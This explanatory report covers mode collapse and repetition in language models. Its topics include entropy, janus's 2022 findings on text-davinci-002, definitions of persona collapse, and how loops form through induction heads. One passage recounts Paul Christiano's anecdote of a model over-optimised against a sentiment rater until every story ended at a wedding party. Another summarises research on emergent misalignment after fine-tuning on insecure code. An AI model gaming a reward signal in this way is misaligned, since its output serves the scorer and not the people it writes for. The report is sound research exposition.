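# Mode collapse in language models: settling on a single persona versus running out of content

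## What are samples, modes and personas in a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text, in principle in almost anyone's voice. Its output often concentrates on one kind of answer or one character, although many others would do. This is called mode collapse. A long conversation can also run out of content, with each turn adding less that is new until the text becomes repetitive or nearly empty. The two failures can look much alike in a transcript.

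In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the testing report released with the model), Anthropic described letting two copies of the model talk to each other with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit phrases, strings of emoji or messages made of blank space. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this, and called the result an attractor state, meaning a pattern that conversations settle into from many different starting points.

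The two copies may share a contemplative, effusive character that shows in free conversation. Or they may have sent blank messages because, with no task and no news, they had run out of things to say. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other and found that each model drifted towards its own end region, which suggests that where a conversation ends up depends on the model and not just on the situation. But when Anthropic repeated its experiment for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), it reported both that different models had distinct "personalities" and that conversations generally lost direction when the copies had no outside goal. Choosing between the two explanations requires some idea of what else the model could have written, and how probable it was.

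### Sampling and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The surrounding software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This drawing is sampling. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 draws, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

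P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Given a prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and the user sees a single sample from it. Early draws matter a good deal because every later probability depends on them. For example, a story that opens with "Grandmother" will develop differently from one that opens with "Captain".

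Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, temperature 2 changes them to 75 and 25 percent, and temperature 0.5 changes them to roughly 99 and 1 percent. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

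Even at temperature 0, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and on a shared server that order depends on how many requests the machine is handling at once. When two tokens are nearly tied, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the texts differ from that point on. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte report a test in which 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs. All 1,000 matched once the engineers made the arithmetic independent of the load. Since the 80 outputs differed because of rounding, they don't show that the model spreads its probability widely, and a count of distinct texts alone is therefore a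 poor measure of variety.

### Modes and entropy

In statistics, the mode is the most common value. Long texts almost never repeat word for word, so that definition is of little use for them. Here, a mode is a region of the distribution that contains much of the probability, such as one typical answer or one typical character. Suppose someone asks a model for a short story 1,000 times and receives 1,000 different texts, 900 about a lighthouse keeper and 100 about a lost dog. The lighthouse keeper stories form the distribution's one dominant mode.

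Mode collapse happens when a model's samples concentrate on one or a few modes even though many other outputs would be acceptable. A model that answers "Paris" every time someone asks for the capital of France has not collapsed in this sense, because no other answer is correct.

The usual measure of spread is entropy. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits; the outcome is still open, but a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

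The entropy of a set of samples depends on how they are sorted. The 1,000 stories in the example have about 0.47 bits when sorted by subject, the same as the lopsided coin, but almost 10 bits when sorted by exact wording. Because every text is unique, that is the most that 1,000 samples can show. A claim that a model has high or low entropy therefore means little unless the reader knows whether its author counted wordings, subjects or speakers.

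### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "mode collapse" comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed training two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a picture came from a collection of real ones rather than from the generator. Training pushes the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to fool it. In theory, given unlimited capacity, this contest has a unique solution in which the generator reproduces the whole distribution of real pictures and the discriminator assigns every picture a probability of one half.

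In practice, the generator can succeed while producing much less variety than the training data contains. The discriminator scores how realistic each picture is, not how much the pictures differ from one another. *An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) gives the example of a generator trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 9. If it draws just one digit perfectly, it may fool the discriminator completely, and then nothing in the training pushes it towards the other nine. The generator can also learn only one handwriting style for a digit. Each kind of picture is a mode of the data, and *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) says that mode collapse is named after generators that produce only some of the modes. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier called this failure "the Helvetica scenario".

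According to Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common. For instance, a generator may produce a set of images that all show the same dog from different angles. Goodfellow attributes collapse to the order in which the generator and discriminator are optimized. A generator trained against the best possible discriminator must cover all the data, whereas one optimized against the current discriminator does best by producing, for every random input, the one image that discriminator rates most likely to be real. Ordinary training updates both networks together and often behaves like the second case. On a toy dataset, the generator produced one mode at a time and moved to another as the discriminator learned to reject the last one.

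Model collapse is different from mode collapse, despite the similar name. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as the decline in performance when developers train each new generation of models on more and more machine-generated data. Without enough fresh real data, it typically appears within a few generations. The simplest example is fitting a bell curve to some data, drawing new data from that curve, and repeating the process with the new data. As *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts, the spread shrinks towards zero, until all the probability sits on a single point. Researchers disagree over whether keeping the real data in the training set, alongside everything the models have generated since, prevents model collapse or only delays it. Model collapse requires retraining, whereas mode collapse can occur in a single model whose parameters never change.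 The two copies of Claude received each other's output as input, but nobody trained a model on it, so their slide into emoji was not model collapse.

### Base models, post-training and personas

The term "mode collapse" is also applied to language models, although their basic training involves no discriminator and heavily penalises omissions. For each token of the training text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model that ignored nine tenths of its data would therefore score very badly. When people speak of mode collapse in a chat model, they usually mean something that happens after this stage.

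Developers build such a model in two steps. The first is pre-training, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token of books, articles, code and forum threads. To predict well, the model has to take into account who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) shows a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. A plausible continuation has to reflect what each of them wants and knows, and the same is true for a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum. A base model therefore continues in whatever voice the text so far suggests, rather than having a single voice of its own. If the text doesn't establish who is speaking, separate samples can introduce quite different speakers.

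Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers take dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust the model's parameters until the Assistant responds the way they want, using example answers, rewards based on human preferences, or a written specification of good behaviour. The users vary, but the Assistant is meant to be the same character throughout, so it becomes the character that speaks by default. Even before post-training, a base model can act as a rudimentary assistant if its input begins with suitable examples. Marks and colleagues cite earlier work that did this with fourteen sample conversations. After post-training, the examples are no longer necessary.

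A persona is the character that a text implies is speaking, including its manner, values, interests and claims about itself. The Assistant is one example. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still be one persona, because their values stay the same and the shift in style is predictable. A change of tone alone therefore does not mean a change of persona, and a single sample is seldom enough to tell whether the persona has changed.

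With personas in the picture, the distribution over answers splits into two parts:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(persona | prompt) × P(answer | persona, prompt)

where the sum runs over all the personas that might be speaking. This is bookkeeping and not a claim about how the network computes (Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona picture explains). But it does show that variety can disappear in two places. If the first factor concentrates on one persona, every answer comes from the same character, who may still tell a thousand different stories. If the second factor concentrates, a whole cast of characters may end up telling the one about the lighthouse keeper.

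Complaints about chat models tend to mix the two. The undated web page *Generative AI mode collapse*, which discusses models of 2023 and 2024, lists prose that all sounds alike, poems that drift into rhyme unasked, and a failure to simulate diverse populations. It also points out that the loss is visible only across many outputs, so a user who reads one polished answer cannot notice it. Its claim that the distribution is now the same at all temperatures is too strong, but raising the temperature can have little effect when one token dominates. If one token has a probability of 99.9 percent and a single rival has the rest, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 still leaves the favourite with about 97 percent. If a hundred equally likely tokens share the remaining 0.1 percent, the favourite falls further, to about 76 percent. The extra variety may not be useful, though, because temperature flattens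 the distribution regardless of whether an alternative introduces a new speaker or a misspelling.

A model's default persona partly persists when the model plays a role, but it is not fixed. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of models' internal features, found that four role-played personas kept a substantial core of the Assistant, which characters in stories lacked. But Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, concluded that post-training ties a model only loosely to its default. They recorded the internal activity of three open models (versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama) in 275 roles. The main difference among the roles was how closely each resembled the Assistant, with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. When they pushed the activity far from the Assistant's end, the models often lapsed into a mystical, theatrical style. This complicates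 the first reading of the Claude conversations, because talk of cosmic unity might come from the trained character or might equally appear when the model has drifted away from it. Lu and colleagues did not run this experiment on Claude.

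## What has "collapse into one persona" been taken to mean?

The phrase "mode collapse" became common in discussions of language models after November 2022, when the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, described the odd behaviour of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. In the post, janus compared it with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. The post was about answers that hardly varied, and janus mentioned only in passing the question of who might be giving them. Later writers extended the phrase from answers to characters, but not all in the same way.

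### Confident answers from text-davinci-002

The opening example was the question "Are bugs real?" At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 kept answering, in some form, that there is no one answer to this question. Many tokens in the reply had a probability above 99 percent. "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same template. At first janus suspected that OpenAI's training examples included diplomatic replies to controversial questions, and that a strange question about insects looked similar enough to trigger the same reply.

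The responses to one fiction prompt made that explanation look too simple. The prompt began a "greentext", a story told in short lines in the style of the forum 4chan, narrated by a lawyer whom Google's chatbot LaMDA had hired through the engineer Blake Lemoine. In sample after sample, the narrator walked out just as the story was getting started. OpenAI's training examples are unlikely to have included many stories like this, so janus inferred that the narrowing had spread well beyond the material the training covered.

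Random numbers make a cleaner test, because every number in the range is an acceptable answer. The prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and ended just before the number, so the model's next-token prediction directly showed the probability of each answer. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than any other number. Across various prompts like this, the top number received between about 10 and 70 percent of the probability. An even spread over 101 numbers has an entropy of 6.7 bits. If one number takes 70 percent and the others share the rest equally, the entropy falls to 2.9 bits.

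People are bad at picking random numbers too, and a model that imitates a person should reproduce the bias. To avoid prompting the model to imitate a person's choice, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. The results were still biased, usually towards the highest number. Small changes of wording mostly kept the same top choice and reordered the numbers below it, while an entirely different prompt often produced a new top choice, typically 97, 33 or 42. A prompt that imitated a session with the programming language Python removed most of the bias, and text-davinci-002 gave a flatter distribution on it than davinci did. So the model could still produce an even spread, but it didn't when someone asked a question in the ordinary way.

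Some people who heard about these results replied that the training had merely lowered the temperature. If so, the candidates would keep their original order, and raising the temperature by the same factor would restore the original distribution. But the order of the numbers in text-davinci-002 bore no visible relation to their order in davinci. (The model's real parent was more likely code-davinci-002, but janus found the same mismatch there.) Raising the temperature also did little to restore the original distribution. At 1.4, the answers about bugs barely changed. At 1.9, they became incoherent, but stayed close to the usual reply until the first nonsense word.

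The behaviour of longer texts convinced janus that something other than temperature was at work. Many of the modes were attractors, which the post defines as "states that generated trajectories reliably converge to despite perturbations". To demonstrate this, janus took an answer generated at temperature 0, which concluded that it is up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. When janus changed one word in the middle and let the model continue from there, the new text accommodated the word and then reached nearly the same conclusion. After a bolder edit, which said that some people believe in bugs because they "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the model repeated the original last sentence word for word. Another edit did lead to a reply that bugs are probably real, but the individual tokens still had very high probabilities. The base model showed no comparable attractors,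 even at low temperature. These are a handful of edits to one answer, so they illustrate what an attractor is but are weak evidence of how common attractors are.

These attractors depended on the prompt. Questions and instructions were most likely to produce narrow output, while some other prompts gave completions about as varied as a base model's, and different prompts led to different endings. In contrast, janus relayed an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, about a model whose stories all reached the same ending. Christiano's team had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard to score well on a program that rated text for positive sentiment. Every story the model continued ended up at a wedding party, apparently because nothing scored higher. Usually the plot got there by a reasonable route, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated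 story about a wedding party.

The wedding party was a global attractor, meaning that every prompt the team tried led to it, although according to Christiano they tried only openings from fiction. In the post, janus guessed that a model first acquires many separate attractors, which merge into one as training against the reward continues. No published samples or counts support the story, and janus told it as "something like this". It is still the clearest early example of a model whose stories all end up at the same subject, but it doesn't indicate whether they all had the same narrator.

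### The correction and the 2023 retest

The post's original title attributed the narrowing to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to earn high scores from that second model. Later in November 2022, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* withdrew the claim because OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. It had used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on fixed examples, in this case demonstrations written by people and model outputs that human labellers had rated seven out of seven. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* also says that davinci-002 was trained with supervised fine-tuning and its successor, davinci-003, with RLHF.

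According to janus, dozens of people had discussed the model's behaviour "due to RLHF" over several months, and none had objected. The correction invalidated that explanation but not the observations themselves. According to a comment under the update, Jan Leike of OpenAI had said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF, the fine-tuning may have copied their behaviour. Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained them.

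The link with reinforcement learning persisted after the correction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (February 2023) still attributed mode collapse to reinforcement learning, saying that the model finds one policy that earns high reward, gets stuck on it and fails to explore others that may be equally good. The next month, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) disputed this. It was the second post from Conjecture, the company where janus had done the original work. The post defined collapse as a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its output, and compared code-davinci-002 (the base model), text-davinci-002 (supervised fine-tuning) and text-davinci-003 (RLHF).

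The RLHF model did not show the peak at 97 on the first random-number prompt from 2022. On another prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, although the author later called that result weaker than hoped because text-davinci-002 did not seem to be answering with a number from the range. Across four prompts, two old and two new, the base model was not consistently the most varied. The measurements were rough because OpenAI's interface did not report the probability of every token.

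The story about the lawyer was no better evidence of a special effect. Of ten continuations from davinci at temperature 0.3, six had somebody leaving, three repeated themselves endlessly and one did neither. This shows that the narrator's departure was not peculiar to text-davinci-002. It doesn't show that davinci would be as predictable at temperature 1, because a temperature of 0.3 narrows any model's output, turning a 60–40 choice into roughly 79–21. The three loops are a separate failure, much closer to running out of content, and according to the post, such repetition was more frequent in the base model.

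In the comments, one experienced user was unpersuaded. They had spent several hours writing Japanese waka verse with text-davinci-003 without getting a single usable poem, while text-davinci-002 varied its topics and even its forms without trouble. The commenter suspected that the measure was at fault. A model may have many choices at every token and still end every story with a wedding, just as a chess grandmaster facing a mediocre player may have many equally good moves that all lead to the same victory.

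A short calculation bears the objection out. If the text determines which kind of ending it has, the entropy splits exactly into two parts:

H(text) = H(ending) + H(text | ending)

Suppose a story has 300 tokens averaging 2 bits each, for a total of 600 bits, and can end in eight equally likely ways. The choice of ending accounts for log₂ 8 = 3 of those bits. If training makes every story end with a wedding and changes nothing else, the average falls to 1.99 bits per token. That drop would be hard to see on a graph, but anyone who read five of the stories would notice the repeated ending. Similarly, the identity of the character speaking accounts for a few bits of a long text, while the wording accounts for hundreds.

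The commenter proposed comparing whole texts by meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. The post's author had tried this and given up, because similar completions got embeddings that were far apart. The author also agreed that collapse is hard to measure, and denied having meant that the 2022 results were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report had come out by then, and according to the post it showed that an RLHF model had lower entropy on some tasks.

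*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two series of models through successive stages of training and found that supervised fine-tuning alone removed 38 percent of the base model's diversity in one series and 62 percent in the other. The models lost more diversity in meaning than in wording. On this evidence, the 2023 post was right that narrowing doesn't require RLHF, but wrong to look for it in the entropy of a single token.

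### From answers to implied authors

A year later, in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) asked instead whether an OpenAI model can still write as if it were many different people. Hamilton borrowed the idea of the implied author from literary theory. This is the author readers infer from a text, as distinct from its real author and its narrator. The implied author is close to what this report calls a persona, and Hamilton described mode collapse as the inability to take on many perspectives.

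The prompts combined two phrasings ("you are" and "write in the style of") with three options for each of six features: education, sexual orientation, ethnicity, gender, the implied reader and the type of story. Three models each wrote one story for each of the resulting 1,458 prompts (2 × 3⁶) at temperature 1, producing 4,374 stories. The oldest model, davinci-instruct-beta, had been trained to follow instructions only from examples. OpenAI added RLHF in text-davinci-003, then further training for conversation in gpt-3.5-turbo, which powered the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

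To detect implied authors, Hamilton used BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar language and lists the words typical of each group. Hamilton treated stories in the same group as the work of a similar author. In the two older models, most stories fitted no coherent group, and the few groups that appeared were based on common words such as "said", "just" and "know". For gpt-3.5-turbo, the program found many more groups, some with specific terms such as "kofi, tree, village, man" and "people, chosen ones, leader". Because a group forms only where stories resemble each other, Hamilton took the larger number of groups as a sign of repetition. Reading the stories supported this, as the same features appeared whatever demographic the prompt specified, and the names Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred.

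The sample stories illustrate the difference. Asked to write a folktale as "a white American person", davinci-instruct-beta wrote about a woman in stiff new jeans who strides past an abandoned subway while a voice warns of "the hootin' hoots". gpt-3.5-turbo wrote about Aria, a kind-hearted girl in a forest village who sings to a crying tree until its leaves grow back. text-davinci-003 set its story in a small Chinese village, so the newest model was not the only one to ignore the requested author.

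The method has an obvious gap because a story's topic does not identify its author. One writer could produce both the tale of Kofi and the tale of the chosen leader, and two very different writers could each write about Kofi. Read literally, the many groups in gpt-3.5-turbo suggest several modes rather than one. The experiment also had no base model for comparison. Because each model answered each prompt only once, the results cannot show how much its stories would have varied for the same prompt. They do support the claim that changing the requested author changed the story less than it should have. Hamilton was similarly careful, placing gpt-3.5-turbo "on the threshold" of failing to represent different authors.

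### Four requirements

All of these experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, which are long obsolete, so their numbers can't be applied to current systems. Their definitions have lasted better and, together with those in papers from 2026, contain four requirements that people often treat as one when they speak of collapse into one persona.

Concentration on one character means that the samples all express the same persona. Plenty of work on mode collapse doesn't require a shared persona. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) defines mode collapse as a model's focus on a small set of high-reward responses at the expense of equally valid alternatives. The paper samples several responses to the same prompt and looks for variety among them, regardless of which persona they seem to express.

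Independence from the prompt means that the same character appears even when the situation calls for a different one. This idea is central to the definition in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes five advisory personas by how far a reply comforts or challenges the person asking, and by whether it supports a realistic view of the situation. Across 1,280 situations from Reddit, human replies changed systematically with the circumstances, whereas three frontier models defaulted to one reassuring persona. The models' internal activity contained information about when to comfort and when to challenge, but their replies did not reliably reflect it. A persona in this study is a way of giving advice, which is narrower than a whole character, so a model that reassures everyone about their divorce might still sound quite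 different when it reviews code.

By editing the answer about bugs, janus tested whether the model would return to its earlier pattern after a disturbance. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) applies the same idea to characters. It counts a region of a model's internal persona space as a basin of attraction to the extent that the region is "privileged", meaning the model tends to converge on it, and "sticky", meaning the model resists leaving it. Small fluctuations within a basin are like a person's moods, and only a move to another basin amounts to a change of character. A model may have several such basins, so a persona can be very hard to dislodge without being the only one available.

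Recurrence across runs means that separate conversations end up the same way. Ko and Geiping's definition of an attractor includes both recurrence and independence from the topic. They checked for recurrence by repeating some of their debates with different random seeds. A set of behaviours recurred in their data, but these may or may not amount to a character.

Recurrence and return can each occur without the other. A model might become a pirate in one conversation and a priest in the next, but stick to each role however hard the user pushed, which would be return without recurrence. Another model might end every conversation as the same cheerful host only because no user had ever steered it elsewhere. If one contrary remark could change its persona, it would show recurrence without return.

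The table sets out which definition requires what. None of them requires all four.

| Definition | One character | Any prompt | Return after a disturbance | Recurrence across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy (*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*) | no | no | no | for one prompt |
| Few high-reward responses (*Forty Shades of Blue*) | no | no | no | for one prompt |
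| Prompt-dependent attractor (janus) | no | no | yes | for one prompt |
| Global attractor (janus) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Loss of implied authors (Hamilton) | one or a few | yes | no | no |
| Persona collapse in advice (Kumar and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Persona basin (*Where is the Mind?*) | one at a time | no | yes | as a tendency |
| Conversational attractor (Ko and Geiping) | no | any topic | no | yes |

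Some papers use similar terms for other things. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "persona collapse" to describe a whole simulated population whose members behave too much alike, although each has a different assigned profile. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) uses "persona manifold collapse" for the finding that more complex persona descriptions lead to less varied behaviour.

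Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, use "collapse" in the sense furthest from the rest. They mean damage to the mechanisms that keep characters distinct and consistent, rather than settling on a single persona. After they fine-tuned four models on insecure code, role-played personas' average answers to a moral questionnaire moved further apart, by 70 percent on their measure, and the repeatability of each persona's answers fell by 75 percent. Fine-tuning on harmless code also reduced repeatability by 60 percent, so much of the instability was unrelated to the harmful content.

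A model can give predictable answers without having a single persona. Suppose a model responds as a curt clerk half the time and as a chatty teacher the other half, and each persona picks 97 seven times out of ten when asked for a random number. The model's answers would be as predictable as any that janus recorded, even though it has two personas. To find out whether a model has a single persona, researchers have to compare its samples on many unrelated prompts and check whether the manner, the values and the claims about the speaker stay the same.

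## How does settling on one persona differ from running out of things to say?

Persona collapse shows up across many conversations, whereas a model runs out of content within a single one. Both make the model's text more predictable, so one overall measure of variety is not enough to distinguish them.

### Two places where entropy can fall

Let Z be the persona that speaks in a run (one conversation from start to end), and let C be the run's content, meaning what the speaker says rather than the exact wording. The total entropy then has two parts:

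H(Z, C) = H(Z) + H(C | Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about which character will speak. H(C | Z) is the average uncertainty about the content once the character is known. Persona collapse means H(Z) is low across runs.

Two imaginary models illustrate the difference. Model A always speaks as the same cheerful tutor and picks one of 64 topics with equal probability. Model B speaks as one of eight equally likely characters, each with one fixed speech.

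| Imaginary model | H(Z) | H(C given Z) | Total | Distinct texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one persona, 64 topics | 0 bits | 6 bits | 6 bits | 64 |
| B: eight personas, one speech each | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits | 8 |

Anyone who counts distinct texts will rank B as the more collapsed model, although only A has a single persona.

Running out of content requires a third quantity, because it happens over time. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the turns of a run, the uncertainty about turn t given the transcript so far is

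hₜ = H(Xₜ | X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁)

A model is running out of content when hₜ falls over the run, until the next turn is almost certain to restate an old one. Suppose model A holds conversations of ten turns. If the tutor draws a new topic at random every turn, hₜ stays at 6 bits and the run contains 60 bits. If the tutor draws a topic once and then restates the same remarks, h₁ is 6 bits and the other nine values are zero. The persona and the opening turns are the same in both cases, and only the later turns differ.

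Unlike running out of content, persona collapse can't be detected in a single run, because a reader can usually tell which persona is speaking after a few turns of any conversation, even when nothing is wrong.

Low next-turn entropy is also not quite the same as emptiness. A model that recites the alphabet, one letter per turn, is perfectly predictable although every turn is new, while random noise is unpredictable and says nothing. Researchers therefore often measure movement in meaning instead. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, cut each run into stretches of ten rounds and turned each stretch into an embedding e. They then computed

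- within-run diversity: 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁), the distance of a stretch from the start of its own run
- divergence degree: 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁), the distance from the stretch just before
- cross-run diversity: 1 minus the average cosine similarity between separate runs at the same point

Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1 and a distance of zero, meaning no measurable difference. If a run jumps to a distant subject and then repeats itself forever, its within-run diversity stays high, but its divergence degree drops to about zero. Cross-run diversity doesn't isolate the persona either, since Model A would score well for its 64 different topics even though the same tutor presents them all.

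### Four combinations

A model can have one persona or many, and its content can be fresh or repeated, which gives four cases. Each case has real examples, though some fit better than others.

Kumar and colleagues found that models giving advice can keep one persona while producing fresh content. Three models took the same reassuring stance towards people with very different problems, but each reply dealt with the new situation. These were single replies, so they show that content varied from one prompt to the next, but not whether it would stay varied over a long conversation.

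The conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 are the best-known candidate for one persona with repeated content. They had a recurring effusive manner and ended in near-silence. Kong and colleagues provide a more systematic case. In their closed loops, where models received only their own earlier output, the meaning of the conversations soon stopped moving far from its starting point. Yet the models remained distinguishable, since a classifier trained to identify which model wrote a text still gave the right model a high probability late in the runs. This is weaker evidence of a persistent character, however, because a classifier might recognise a model by its punctuation.

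The clearest examples of a model repeating its content across many personas come from base models. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave the open base model Pythia the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences and used greedy decoding (temperature 0). Repetition set in in 82 percent of the continuations. One loop came from a chemistry text about ruthenium and iridium catalysts, and another advertised a free download of a *Mortal Kombat* film. The loops have different speakers, a chemist and a pirate website, but the prompts had supplied those voices.

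Kong and colleagues came close to the same combination without changing the prompt. They trained a small model with rewards for diverse output, the only one of thirteen kinds of intervention that significantly increased diversity across runs. Diversity rose because each run repeated its own, often nonsensical, sequence. This resembles model B, except that nonsense has no recognisable speaker, so it would be a stretch to call the runs' many modes personas.

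A base model under ordinary sampling can combine many personas with fresh content. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue the openings of 5,000 web texts for up to 200 tokens. They used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. The continuations largely avoided loops and were about as diverse as human writing. The researchers did not count personas, but the openings were written by many people and so supplied many different voices.

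### How a repeated phrase feeds itself

Holtzman and colleagues also produced some of the most famous loops with the same GPT-2. They gave it a news item about English-speaking unicorns and used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation. The model kept repeating the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico. They also found that the probability of a repeated phrase rose with every repetition, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones.

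In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability of its tokens. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90 percent of its tokens, and further copies raised it almost steadily, up to a ceiling. The probability rose fastest for sentences that were likely to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which makes it especially prone to loops. Only 0.02 percent of the sentences in their Wikipedia corpus repeated the one before, so the looping does not come from imitating ordinary prose.

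Much of the copying happens in attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the circuit as a pair of heads in different layers and defines the behaviour on sequences of random tokens, where meaning cannot help predict the next token.

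Take one of the loops that Xu and colleagues recorded, a sentence about the location of a lunar crater that begins "The South Crater is located". It develops as follows:

1. The model writes the sentence once, for ordinary reasons.
2. It later writes "South" again. An earlier head has labelled each token with the token before it, so the induction head can match this "South" to the place where "Crater" followed.
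3. The probability of "Crater" rises. If the model writes it, the same match now favours "is", then "located", and so on to the end of the sentence.
4. The transcript now contains two copies, which both point to the same continuation. The next repetition is likelier still.

The same machinery also lets a model reuse a name from earlier in a document or follow a pattern in a few examples. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, so copying does not depend on a single component that could be turned off. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) disabled just three of the strongest induction heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model largely lost the ability to recognise letter patterns from examples. They suspect that the heads detect a pattern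 and that separate "repetition neurons" then promote the repeated output. Disabling such neurons in the middle layers reduced repetition with little loss of pattern recognition, so the two abilities are at least partly separable.

Copying heads explain how a loop continues better than how it begins. Mahaut and Franzon compared identical repeated text when the loop arose spontaneously after ordinary prose and when the prompt already contained the sequence twice. When the prompt contained the copies, the model's confidence started low and rose quickly, and some heads counteracted the repetition. In the spontaneous loops, the model's confidence was high from the first cycle, and most heads contributed a little. The copying heads common to both conditions reached full strength only after about two cycles, so something else had started the spontaneous loops.

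### What starts a loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They argue that a model repeats itself when the next useful step is hard to identify and going back is easy. This explanation is close to the everyday meaning of having nothing to say.

Their demonstration uses a small maze. From a central junction, five paths lead outwards, and only one reaches the goal. The training examples take the correct path with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. A model that cannot tell the paths apart has to divide the 0.7 among them:

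0.7 / 5 = 0.14 for each path, against 0.3 for going back

Going back is the most probable single move, although the forward moves together are more probable. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable move, so the model repeatedly returns to the start. A small transformer trained on the maze behaved this way and reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of attempts, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

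Real reasoning models showed a similar pattern on competition mathematics. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in about 30 percent of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it had learned from, looped in 4 percent. The small model looped on 51 percent of the hardest problems and 13 percent of the easiest. Raising the temperature removed most loops by making sampling more random, but this did not teach the small model which step to take next, and the small model's answers stayed longer than the larger model's.

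The maze experiment also links this explanation to an older one about training data. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found that models repeat themselves more when their training text is repetitive, and that blocking attention to repeated words during training greatly reduces this repetition. In the maze, one looping example in every thousand was enough to make the probability of going back rise towards 1 once a loop had begun. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

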